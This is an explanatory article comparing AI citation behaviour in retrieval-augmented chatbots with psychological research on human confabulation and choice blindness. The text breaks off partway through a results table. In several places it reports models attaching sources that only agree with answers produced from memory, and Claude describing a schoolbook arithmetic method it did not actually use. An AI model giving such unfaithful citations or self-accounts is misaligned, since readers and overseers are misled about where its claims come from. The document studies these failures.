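# Do AI citations come after the answer? Post hoc citation and research on human confabulation

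## What does it mean for a citation to come after the answer?

Post hoc citation means attaching a source to a statement that an AI system has already written. These systems are chatbots and AI search engines built on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Many of them answer a question in a few sentences and mark each sentence with a number, such as "[1]", that links to a web page or document. Readers usually take the number to mean that the sentence came from that source. But a system can also write an answer from what it learned in training and then pick a document that agrees with it. The result looks the same on the screen as an answer drawn from the document.

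People sometimes do something similar when they sincerely explain a choice with reasons that played no part in it. Psychologists call this confabulation, and AI researchers have borrowed the word.

### How a model writes a sentence and its marker

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", where a model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word. To write, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the result. Once "all" has been added, "the" becomes the most likely next word, at 0.77. A hundred-word answer takes a hundred or more of these rounds, and the input to each round is all the text so far, including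 the words the model has just produced.

The probabilities depend on the network's parameters, often billions of numbers. Training has the model predict the next word throughout an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters when it is wrong. The model learns facts in the process, so it can answer "Where is the Louvre Museum located?" without consulting a document. Jurafsky and Martin report that such facts seem to be stored in the connections of particular layers of the network. This store is the model's parametric memory. It contains no private files and nothing from after the date of training, and the model states wrong facts from it as fluently as right ones. An ungrounded system has no other source, so any reference it gives also comes from parametric memory.

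A retrieval-grounded system puts documents into the model's input. The usual name for the method, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, goes back to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which paired parametric memory with a "non-parametric" one, a collection of texts that people can inspect and replace as the world changes. In the basic version a search component takes the question *q* and returns the most relevant passages, *R(q)*. Software then pastes the passages and the question into one prompt, and the model continues the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin write the probability of an answer with tokens *x₁* to *xₙ* as

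p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ p(xᵢ | R(q); instruction; q; x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Each token depends on the passages, the instruction, the question and the answer so far. The parameters make up the function *p* itself, so they are not listed among the conditions. The model can therefore still use its parametric memory when retrieval adds passages, and nothing in the formula forces it to take a given fact from them.

The model generates the citation marker in the same way. The simplest method is to ask for it. One prompt that Jurafsky and Martin quote tells the model to use only the search results provided and to cite for any factual claim. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied the point at which the marker appears. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, a document reading "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and had it complete the sentence "The capital of Uganda is". After "Kampala",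 the next token can be an opening bracket, which begins a citation, or a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. Van Dort and Heuss measured the model's tendency to cite as the difference between the scores of those two tokens. The model predicts a "[1]" of this kind as it does any other token, and the marker isn't based on a separate log of which passage the model drew on.

### Support and origin

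Anyone who follows a marker can check whether the passage backs the sentence. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, describe the marker as a promise about something further, namely provenance: follow it and you will find where the sentence came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, turned the difference into a definition. Take a statement *s*, the set *A* of passages that the system has retrieved as context, and a passage *a*. Citing *a* for *s* is faithful if

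- *a* belongs to *A*,
- *a* supports *s*, and
- *a* had a causal effect on the model's producing *s*.

A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement. Most evaluations test only this, usually by having a second model judge whether the passage implies the statement. Requiring that the system retrieved the passage rules out invented references, as well as real documents that the model learned the fact from during training but that were never in the input. Wallat and colleagues hold that when an answer comes from parametric memory (what the model learned in training), a faithful model would cite itself or leave the citation out.

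*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) makes the same distinction, calling sources that support an output "corroborative" and sources that helped produce it "contributive."

Wallat and colleagues give a simple example. A system is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and retrieves two documents. Document 1 states that the capital of Germany is Berlin, and Document 2 states that Berlin has the best night-life. The model answers "Berlin" and cites both.

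Suppose the model took "Berlin" from document 1. Citing document 1 is then faithful, or, as Wallat and colleagues put it, right for the right reason. Now suppose the model had the fact in its parametric memory, would have written "Berlin" whatever the documents contained, and cited document 1 because its text agreed. Citing document 1 is then post-rationalization. The citation is still correct, and a reader who follows it finds the answer confirmed, but the document played no part in producing the answer. The same process can also produce a wrong citation, as when the model cites document 2 just because the word "Berlin" appears there, in a remark about bars. A checker that compares the statement with the source would reject document 2, but it would accept document 1 whether or not the model had taken the answer from it.

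A passage can also influence the answer without containing the statement it is cited for. Wallat and colleagues include this less obvious case in a diagram. Citing such a passage doesn't meet their definition either, because the passage doesn't support the statement.

How a system came to cite document 1 matters little to a reader who opens and reads it, because the document is evidence about the German capital either way. It matters more for readers who do not or cannot check. Van Dort and Heuss give the example of a medical system that recalls a drug interaction from training and attaches a document that happens to confirm it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) go further in *Cited but Unused*, arguing that a passage lacks "confirmatory power" if it agrees with a claim it did not produce. That is too strong for a sound, independent document that somebody actually reads, but it is a fair point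 about selection. A system that looks for agreement after its answer is fixed will tend to find the passage that agrees and pass over the one that does not, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Order on the page and order of causes

The phrase "after the answer" can describe when a marker was written or what caused it, and the literature often confuses the two. Khan and Bhuyan define post-rationalization by sequence, saying that models "write the answer first and then attach a citation" to a passage that looks close enough. Taken literally, this definition covers every marker at the end of a sentence. Their prompt required each sentence to end with exactly one citation, so every marker in their experiment came after the text it was attached to. Yet they counted only a minority of the citations as unfaithful, using a test that copies words from the answer into an unrelated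 passage, which suggests they wanted to know what caused each citation.

Post hoc citation means that the system adds the source in a separate step after the answer exists. Post-rationalization means that the model cites a passage because it fits an answer that came from elsewhere. Either can occur without the other, because the first term describes the order of steps and the second describes the cause of the citation. A citation placed after a sentence can still correctly identify the source of that sentence, just as a historian can write a footnote last and still name the archive the claim came from. Conversely, a model may begin with "According to document 1" and fill in the rest from parametric memory, so that the document contributes nothing to the claim.

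In some designs, the order of steps settles the causal question. If a system searches for sources only after the answer is finished, a document that was not in the input before then cannot have shaped the text as a retrieved passage. Wallat and colleagues call such post hoc designs unfaithful by design. A late step that chose among passages already in the input could in principle name the one the model had used.

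The order of words on the page is also a poor guide to the order of causes, because a model can settle on a later word before it writes the earlier ones. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes experiments on the company's own Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended the second in "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to write word by word and pick a rhyme at the end, but they found a representation of "rabbit" active inside the network before the second line began. When they suppressed it, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted the concept "green" at that point, the line ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The planned last word had helped to determine the words before it. The experiment involved verse, and it is not evidence that models choose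 a source before they write a sentence.

### Why only an intervention can tell

A model can write "The capital of Germany is Berlin [1]" whether the answer came from document 1 or from parametric memory. The text is identical in both cases, so reading it more closely can't show where the answer came from. It can help to intervene by changing one thing, keeping the rest fixed, and seeing whether the output changes.

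In the Berlin case, one could edit document 1 to name Bonn and ask again. An answer of "Bonn" would show that the model was using the document, and an answer of "Berlin" would point to memory. Abbas and colleagues ran this test on many numerical facts, mostly dates. They found a value that occurred in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. They classed the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the original. They set aside answers that gave neither value or both.

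A model can use a source even when it could have answered without one. Abbas and colleagues identified 220 claims for which Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, could produce the value with no passages in its input. For 191 of these claims, the model still followed the edited passage when given one. So if a model has "Berlin" in parametric memory, that is only weak evidence that it ignored document 1.

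Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and see how its output changes. When Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, the model answered "Austin", and its internal activity included a representation of Texas. Replacing that with a representation of California changed the answer to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step to reach its answer. Van Dort and Heuss applied the same approach to citations. They ran the model once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, copied internal values from one run into the other, and measured how much this changed the model's preference for writing the opening bracket of a citation.

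Wallat and colleagues derive two testable requirements for a faithful citation. If somebody alters the relevant information in the cited document, the statement should change, or at least the process that produced it should, for instance by falling back on other evidence. If somebody adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. A faithful citation must meet both requirements, but meeting them doesn't prove that a citation is faithful.

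Interventions are also hard to interpret in cases like Berlin, where the passage and parametric memory are each enough to produce the answer. If the passage is deleted, the model still gives the answer, but it may have used the passage in the original run. Editing the passage can mislead too, because, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, a model might use a passage and still not repeat a false value planted in it. The share of claims they classed as memory grew as they moved the false date further from the true one. The definition treats causal effect as yes or no, but measured effects come in degrees that depend partly on the test.

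### Where confabulation comes in

Confabulation is a sincere account of one's memories or reasons that is not based on what happened. Clinicians use the word when patients with brain damage or dementia recall events that never took place, and psychologists also use it when healthy people give wrong explanations for their own choices. Unlike a liar, a person who confabulates believes the account and does not mean to deceive.

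AI citations can be compared with human confabulation because a citation is a kind of explanation. Wallat and colleagues class citations that a model writes along with its answer as self-explanations, the system's own account of where a statement came from. Like people's accounts of their choices, these can fit the facts and sound reasonable but still get the cause wrong. Anthropic found an example in arithmetic. Claude added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths inside the network, one estimating the sum and the other determining its last digit. When asked how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but learned to do them separately, without such text to go by.

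In the same article, Anthropic uses "confabulate" for something else, which is giving a plausible but untrue answer about a person when the model recognises only their name. The word therefore covers both invented facts and mistaken accounts of causes. Whether a language model can be sincere at all is a separate dispute.

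## Do people know why they made a choice?

A reason can fit a choice without having caused it, just as a passage can support a sentence that a model would have written anyway. To test whether people know what caused their choices, psychologists change one feature of a situation, see whether choices shift, and then ask people what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed decades of such experiments and added several small ones. They concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices, and that their explanations are mostly inferences. Later work has considerably narrowed this claim but has not refuted it.

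### Influences that people fail to name

In their best-known study, presented as a consumer survey, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked passers-by which was the best quality. The 52 participants chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have mattered, virtually everyone denied it, often with a worried look. The researchers found the effect by accident, after failing to sway people with the smell of the garments. They guessed that shoppers look along a row and hold off choosing until they near the end.

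The pairs were identical, so differences in the fabric can't explain why people preferred one to another. But the four-to-one ratio describes the group and doesn't show which individuals were swayed by position. Some people would have picked the rightmost pair anyway. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some people may have denied the effect just to avoid looking foolish.

That worry is smaller in their word-association experiment. They had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later asked them, among other things, to name a detergent. Students who had learned that pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight pairs, learning the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected word from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent,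 or that their mother used it.

When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that they had probably had an effect. To see whether this was real awareness, Nisbett and Wilson divided the number of students who reported an influence on each word by the estimated number who had actually been influenced. The result ranged from 0 to 244%, meaning that for some words no students reported an influence, and for others far more reported one than the estimate.

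People also name influences that had no effect. In another of the experiments, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moving readers found the passage, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had added to the impact.

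### Reasons as inferences

Nisbett and Wilson propose that people answer "why" questions by judging which causes are plausible, rather than by looking back at the mental process itself. If someone says they enjoyed a party because they liked the people there, on this account they have consulted a common belief about why people enjoy parties, and perhaps checked that no enemies were present. Such beliefs come from explicit rules ("I stopped because the light changed"), the surrounding culture, experience, or a resemblance between the supposed cause and its effect. Anthropic similarly suggests that Claude learned to explain addition from human explanations, separately from learning to add.

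If this is right, an outsider who shares the same beliefs should give the same reasons. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. Women read a file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The experimenters varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee during the interview. The participants rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who had not seen the file, estimated how such facts would affect their own judgment.

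| Judgment | Correlation between participants' reports and outsiders' estimates | Correlation between participants' reports and actual effects |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were very accurate about intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose estimates correlated 0.98 with the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson attribute this to culture: people share clear ideas about what counts as evidence of intelligence, but much less clear ideas about what makes someone likeable. They conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than one an outsider could give from a general description.

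These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear, because each is based on group averages for only five facts. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that several of the studies used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalysed the job-applicant data and found clear evidence that participants did have access to their mental processes. They also argued that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report, and had stated their position so that no result could refute it. This last objection has some merit, because one can always attribute an accurate report to a belief that happened to be right. The comparison with outsiders partly answers it, because it specifies a result that would count against the theory.

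Smith and Miller also object that Nisbett and Wilson define causality in a way that denies participants access to it. Ericsson and Simon (1980) explain the problem more concretely in *Verbal Reports as Data*. Many of the experiments compare two groups who go through different conditions. A participant experiences only one condition and can't remember why they behaved differently from people in the other, so asking them about the difference invites them to theorize.

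Ericsson and Simon's own account is that people hold what they are attending to in short-term memory, and can report it accurately if they think aloud or are asked promptly. People can't report information they never attended to, so they have to infer an answer when asked about it. Ericsson and Simon cite a card-sorting experiment in which people stated a rule and then placed a card. In 34,408 trials, people put the card somewhere other than where they had said only 11 times. But saying where a card will go is much easier than saying why one likes a teacher.

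The two sides also interpret the same classic experiment differently. In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Nisbett and Wilson add that some people had first seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and that all of them credited it and denied that the real hint had helped. Ericsson and Simon point out that people who described the solution as arriving in one step didn't report the hint, but everyone who described more than one step did. That suggests some people had noticed an intermediate step and could recall it.

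Ericsson and Simon also object that most of the studies waited too long before questioning people. That objection doesn't apply to the stocking study, where the interviewer asked as soon as people had chosen. Their point about attention fits it better, because shoppers who were inspecting the stockings had no reason to notice where each pair lay.

### Split-brain patients and the interpreter

It is hard to be sure what ordinary participants knew, but easier with split-brain patients. Surgeons have cut these patients' corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres joining the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. Each half receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand. In most people only the left half can speak.

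In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga described the most famous test, which he ran with Joseph LeDoux. They showed a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snow scene to the right. The patient then chose matching pictures from a set that both hemispheres could see. The right hand, which the left hemisphere controls, correctly pointed to a chicken, and the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, correctly pointed to a shovel.

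The researchers then asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, had no information about the snow, although the shovel and the hand were in plain view. The patient replied at once that the chicken went with the claw, and that you needed a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Nothing in the wording shows that the first half of this answer was right and the second half was invented.

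Gazzaniga and LeDoux called the capacity behind such answers the "interpreter". In Gazzaniga's view, the left hemisphere constantly looks for order and reasons, even where there are none. This can make people's guesses less accurate. In another experiment, a light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time and at the bottom otherwise, in random order, and people guess where it will appear next. Always guessing "top" would make them right 80% of the time. But people look for a pattern and get only 68%, the expected score for guessing "top" on 80% of trials (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). When split-brain patients used the right hemisphere, they settled on "top". When researchers asked the left hemisphere to explain its strategy, it always produced a theory.

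*A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes a patient, PS, whose right hemisphere could read. When researchers showed that hemisphere the words "stand up", PS stood, then said he had needed to stretch. LeDoux and colleagues call this pure confabulation, because the speaking hemisphere had no access to the instruction. Drawing on Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, the researchers at the time proposed that PS became aware of an action "he" had not started, found the mismatch uncomfortable, and eased the discomfort by giving a reason.

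There are good reasons to be cautious about generalising from these patients. They are few, all had a history of epilepsy, and Gazzaniga acknowledges that the first three were unusual in how much language their right hemispheres could handle. Another patient, J.W., began to speak from the right hemisphere 13 years after surgery. The separation between the hemispheres is also less complete than the classic account suggests. *Visual integration across fixation*, a study of the patient DDC, cites growing evidence that split-brain patients can detect and locate objects anywhere in view, and can respond by speech or with either hand. But detecting something on the left doesn't amount to identifying it as a snow scene, so this evidence doesn't support the patient's explanation about the chicken shed.

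Split-brain cases show that a person can give a fluent, sincere reason with no information about the real cause. But information can cross between the hemispheres in a healthy brain, so these cases can't show how often people with intact brains do the same.

### Confabulation after brain damage

Clinicians see confabulation particularly in Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that results from a lack of vitamin B1 and often follows heavy drinking. A patient who has spent weeks in hospital may answer a question about yesterday by confidently describing a day at work. Clinicians call this *provoked* confabulation because a question prompts it. The errors are often modest, and healthy people make similar ones when they try to recall something they have half forgotten. *Spontaneous* confabulation is rarer and usually involves damage to the frontal lobes. The patient volunteers false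 memories and may act on them, for example by trying to leave for a meeting that took place decades ago.

The traditional explanation of confabulation is that patients fill gaps in memory without realising it. But many people with severe amnesia simply say that they don't remember, so many researchers think confabulation also requires a failure to check memories, which leads the patient to accept a real but misplaced memory, or a plausible guess, as an answer. In a related result, Gazzaniga reports that when split-brain patients are tested on their memory for new information, the left hemisphere produces many false reports and the right hemisphere gives a much more accurate account.

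Misremembering what happened yesterday is a different mistake from giving a false reason for a choice. A patient who falsely remembers spending yesterday at work makes the first mistake. The shoppers made only the second, since they knew which stockings they had chosen but were wrong about why. Choice blindness experiments, in which healthy people justify an option they had rejected, involve both.

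### A modern test of self-knowledge

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had looked for situations in which people would be wrong. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied a common kind of decision, in which people weigh several features of an option against each other. Their five studies included 1,144 people in the United States.

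In the first two studies, participants made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. A third study used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered to them and said which strategies they had used.

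To check these reports, Morris and colleagues worked out from the choices themselves how each person had decided. In the standard model, the value of an option is

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each *x* is the option's score on an attribute and each *w* is the weight that the person gives it. The researchers searched for the weights that best fitted a person's choices. They also tested for three shortcuts: deciding on one attribute alone, giving every attribute that matters the same weight, and noting only which option is better on each attribute without regard to how much better. Only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum. Earlier studies had assumed that everybody did, and so had probably misjudged how well people knew their own minds.

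The table below shows the results for the two studies of homes and the study of films. The first three rows give the correlation between the weights each person reported and the weights that fitted that person's choices, averaged across people.

| Measure | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
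| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Only each person's three most important attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Share who described their whole strategy correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the second row shows that these participants don't account for the result. People were worse at describing their strategy, but still did two to three times better than the chance rate of about 17%.

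In the remaining two studies, Morris and colleagues applied a version of Nisbett and Wilson's standard. They showed each observer all of one earlier participant's choices and paid the observer for accurately inferring that person's weights and strategy. Observers averaged a correlation of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the 0.80 and 0.57 of the people who had made the choices. This was a stricter test than the study with Bellows, in which outsiders had only a summary. The people who had chosen evidently knew something that observers could not infer from the choices or from common beliefs.

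Morris and colleagues think this was probably introspection but don't claim to have proved it. People could instead have drawn on memories of earlier decisions, or on private theories such as "I'd hate a small home". Two results count against these alternatives. Experience of renting homes or choosing films did not make people more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background.

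Morris and colleagues described the first two studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. The scientists' average prediction for the correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.44, about half the true figure. Three predicted 0.80, and nobody went higher. Senior faculty were the least accurate, with an average prediction of 0.32. The scientists' average prediction for strategies, 36%, was almost exactly right.

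This is strong evidence against the view that people generally don't know their own reasons, but it doesn't overturn the stocking study. The attributes were all listed in a table, and the instructions told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Nobody had to report an influence like position on the page, which would tend to cancel out because the researchers randomised the order of the options. Morris and colleagues suggest a tougher test, in which researchers would shift choices with subtle visual cues and see whether participants can report the change.

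### When reports of reasons are accurate

The two sides of the older dispute nearly agree on when people can report causes accurately. Nisbett and Wilson expect accurate reports when the real cause comes to mind easily and seems plausible, and there are few other plausible causes. For example, if a stranger hits you and walks off, you will know why you dislike the stranger. Ericsson and Simon add that the question should concern something the person attended to, come soon afterwards, and ask about a particular occasion. The choices between homes met most of these conditions, although the questions asked people to generalise over 100 decisions.

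People tend to invent reasons when they didn't notice the real cause, or it seems too odd to count as a reason, and a better-sounding one is available. The order in which they saw the options is a typical example of such a cause. Another is something that didn't happen. A person may sense that someone dislikes them because that person wasn't friendly, but point to a remark as the reason. People also easily miss small causes of large effects. Insomniacs Nisbett interviewed for an earlier study blamed their sleeplessness on stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked overheated rooms and irregular hours. People are more likely to invent reasons after a delay, because they forget the details and fall back on stock explanations.

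People's confidence in their explanation of a choice is a poor guide to whether the explanation is accurate. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would feel most certain when a cause was obvious and plausible, whether or not it had any effect. Morris and colleagues found that accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people's ratings of their own insight did not predict it.

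## Do people notice when their choice has been switched?

Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study could not show that any particular shopper had given a wrong reason. In 2005, a group at Lund University in Sweden published an experiment that could. They let people choose between two options, secretly handed them the one they had turned down, and asked why they had chosen it. If someone gave a reason that fit only the rejected option, it couldn't have been the reason for their original choice.

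### The switched photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter held up two cards and the participant pointed to one. For three of the pairs, the experimenter had hidden a second card behind each visible one, showing the other face. He laid the pictures face down and slid the hidden card with the rejected face across the table, covering the chosen card with his sleeve. The participant picked up the card about two seconds later and explained the choice. Participants also explained three choices that the experimenter had not switched.

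Participants reported only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time, although the researchers counted any sign that something had gone wrong. These figures cover 118 people and exclude two who saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly. Afterwards, an interviewer asked whether anything had seemed odd, then described the switches and invited anyone who claimed to have noticed them to pick out the switched photographs. Including correct picks, even from people who also picked unswitched photographs, participants detected no more than 26% of the switches.

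Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to look at each pair. Unlimited time helped a little, but even with the less similar faces, people given unlimited time reported no more than 27% of the switches on the spot. Before revealing the trick, the interviewer asked participants who had raised no suspicion whether they would notice such a switch, and 84% said they would.

Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness, after change blindness, people's tendency to miss large changes in a scene when something briefly interrupts their view. The name implies that people fail to notice the switch, but the experiment showed only that they failed to report it.

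### Reasons for the wrong face

Raters compared explanations given after a switch with explanations of real choices, without knowing which were which. The two sets were about equally long, detailed, emotional and confident, and people said "I don't know" or laughed no more often after a switch. People questioned their own motives more often after a switch, but only in 5% of those explanations.

Johansson and colleagues then sorted the explanations of switched choices by content. Reasons at one end of the scale fitted only the face in the participant's hand, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman praised the other woman's dark hair. Reasons at the other end fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a picture of a solemn face mentioned the woman's smile. An explanation went into either of these groups only if all three raters agreed. The explanations in between, such as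 "she has a nice face", could apply to either face. The researchers placed these nearer the first end if they were unusually detailed or emotional, and nearer the second if the speaker sounded unsure.

The remark about dark hair is a false explanation of the choice, and we can tell this from one person on one occasion, without comparing groups. The remark about the smile shows that the original reason survived the switch. "She has a nice face" doesn't show whether the person gave their real reason. The same is true of almost any explanation of an ordinary choice, because without a switch there is no second face to check it against.

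Johansson and colleagues also suggested, more radically, that if people explain real and switched choices in the same way, they may make up their reasons in both cases. The Lund group's later overview, *Choice Blindness*, adds that comparisons of word frequency and meaning also found very few differences between the two kinds of explanation, and suggests treating confabulation as the norm. This doesn't follow, because two explanations can read alike and have different origins, just as two citations can. When Morris and colleagues compared people's reports with how they had actually chosen, many of the reports were accurate.

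### From jam to politics

Researchers have since switched many other kinds of choice, including those of people who rate AI answers and of language models themselves. The Lund group began in a supermarket, where Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, asked 180 shoppers to taste two jams and smell two teas. The jars had a lid at each end and a different product in each half, so the experimenter could switch the contents by turning them over. Shoppers then sampled their favourite again and explained why they preferred it. They detected no more than half of the switches, even when the pair was cinnamon-apple and grapefruit jam, or tea smelling of mango and of the aniseed drink Pernod. Promising people the product they chose as a gift didn't help them detect switches. With tea, those expecting a gift detected fewer, 20% against 46% for the rest.

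People may not care much which of two jams they prefer, so the group next tested moral opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. Some people rated general principles and others rated current issues, such as government surveillance of email. When a participant turned the page over the back of the clipboard, a strip of paper carrying some of the statements stuck to the clipboard and exposed reversed versions underneath. For example, "forbidden" became "permitted", but the participant's rating stayed the same. The experimenter then asked participants to explain two of the reversed answers.

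Sixty-nine percent of participants accepted at least one of the two reversals. Raters who didn't know the original answers judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally against their own earlier view at least once. Even participants with strong opinions sometimes accepted a reversal, failing to correct 31% of the reversed answers they had marked at the very end of the scale.

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used the method during the 2010 Swedish election. They gave voters a survey of 12 issues that divided the left and right coalitions. For 113 voters, the experimenter secretly pasted in a false set of answers, with about seven altered, so that the total favoured the other side. Of these voters, 92% accepted a total that contradicted their original position. Their voting intentions then moved towards the false total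 by an average of 16 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale, compared with 2 millimetres in a control group.

Hall and colleagues concluded that 48% of these voters were open to changing sides, but that figure includes the 12% who were undecided both before and after. Ten per cent moved from one coalition to the other, 19% became undecided, and 6% went from undecided to decided.

The shift did not appear in Argentina. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) tested 56 people in the street and 3,106 online before the 2015 presidential election. People accepted many of the false answers, but none of those in the street changed their vote. Online, 5% did, compared with 3.9% of a control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

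The table gives the share of switches that people reported in each of these experiments.

| What the experimenters switched | Reported at once | Reported at once or later |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faces | 13% | 26% at most |
| Jam | 14% | 33% |
| Tea | 14% | 32% |
| Moral principles | 34% | 44% |
| Current moral issues | 49% | 50% |
| Political answers, Sweden | 22% | – |
| Political answers, Argentina, in person | 40% | – |
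| Political answers, Argentina, online | 45% | – |

The rows use somewhat different measures. The later figures for jam and tea include people who said only that the sample seemed stronger or sweeter the second time. In the online experiment, people counted as reporting a switch if they asked to change the answer, but they also asked to change about 7% of the answers that had not been altered.

The online experiment was large enough to pick up a subtler effect, which was that people were less confident in the switched answers they let stand. Participants rated their confidence in each answer before they could change it. Their ratings averaged 74 out of 100 for switched answers they let stand, compared with 80 for real answers of similar strength. Of the 816 people who let both of their switched answers stand, 60% were less confident in those two than in two real ones.

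Rieznik and colleagues call this "unconscious detection of self-deception". The drop in confidence is good evidence that people detected the switch in some way, but not that they did so unconsciously. People who had a conscious doubt and dismissed it would have produced the same data. The supermarket experiment found no drop in confidence, but it had only about 140 ratings for each product and could easily have missed one this small.

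### Defending an answer can change it

People who defend an opinion they never gave may come to hold it. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, the first with 140 participants, in which false beliefs about one's own earlier answers, together with made-up reasons for them, led to lasting changes of attitude. In a related experiment, reported in *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, the change was still there when participants came back after about a week, and it was largest in people who had been free to explain the false answers at whatever length they liked.

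That last result suggests that giving reasons contributes to the effect. Strandberg's doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, also treats made-up reasoning as an important part of it. *Depolarizing American voters*, a study that gave Americans false feedback about their survey answers, proposes that people infer the reasons behind their own answers as they would for any other behaviour. On this account, a false answer acts as false evidence about one's own opinions. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's view of how people explain themselves.

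The change in preference caused by a switch can fade within about two weeks. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) had 32 people in Singapore choose between faces on a computer and then rate every face. After explaining a real choice, people rated the chosen face 0.91 standard deviations above the rejected one. After a switch, the gap was only 0.38. When 25 of them rated the faces again about two weeks later, the gaps were nearly equal, at 0.58 for real choices and 0.55 for switched ones.

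### Noticing without saying so

The Singapore experiment also suggests that people who say nothing may still have noticed a switch. Participants reported 17% of the switches when they happened, and only 12 of the 32 participants reported any. Everyone then answered a written question about whether they had noticed any problems with the task. The question didn't mention switches, but another 12 people described them, bringing the total to three quarters of the participants. Taya and colleagues warn that some of the later reports may have been guesses.

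Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, set out to separate noticing a switch from reporting it. They ran two experiments on a computer. In the first, 41 people each chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs 30 times, and the computer switched eight of their choices. In the second, 23 people chose between black-and-white photographs of women's faces, much as in the original study. Participants saw their supposed choice on screen for five seconds before being asked to explain it, while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. At the end, the researchers revealed the trick and asked people to mark the switched pairs on a sheet showing all of them.

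| Result | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---:|---:|
| Switches reported at once | 185 of 328 (56%) | 110 of 184 (60%) |
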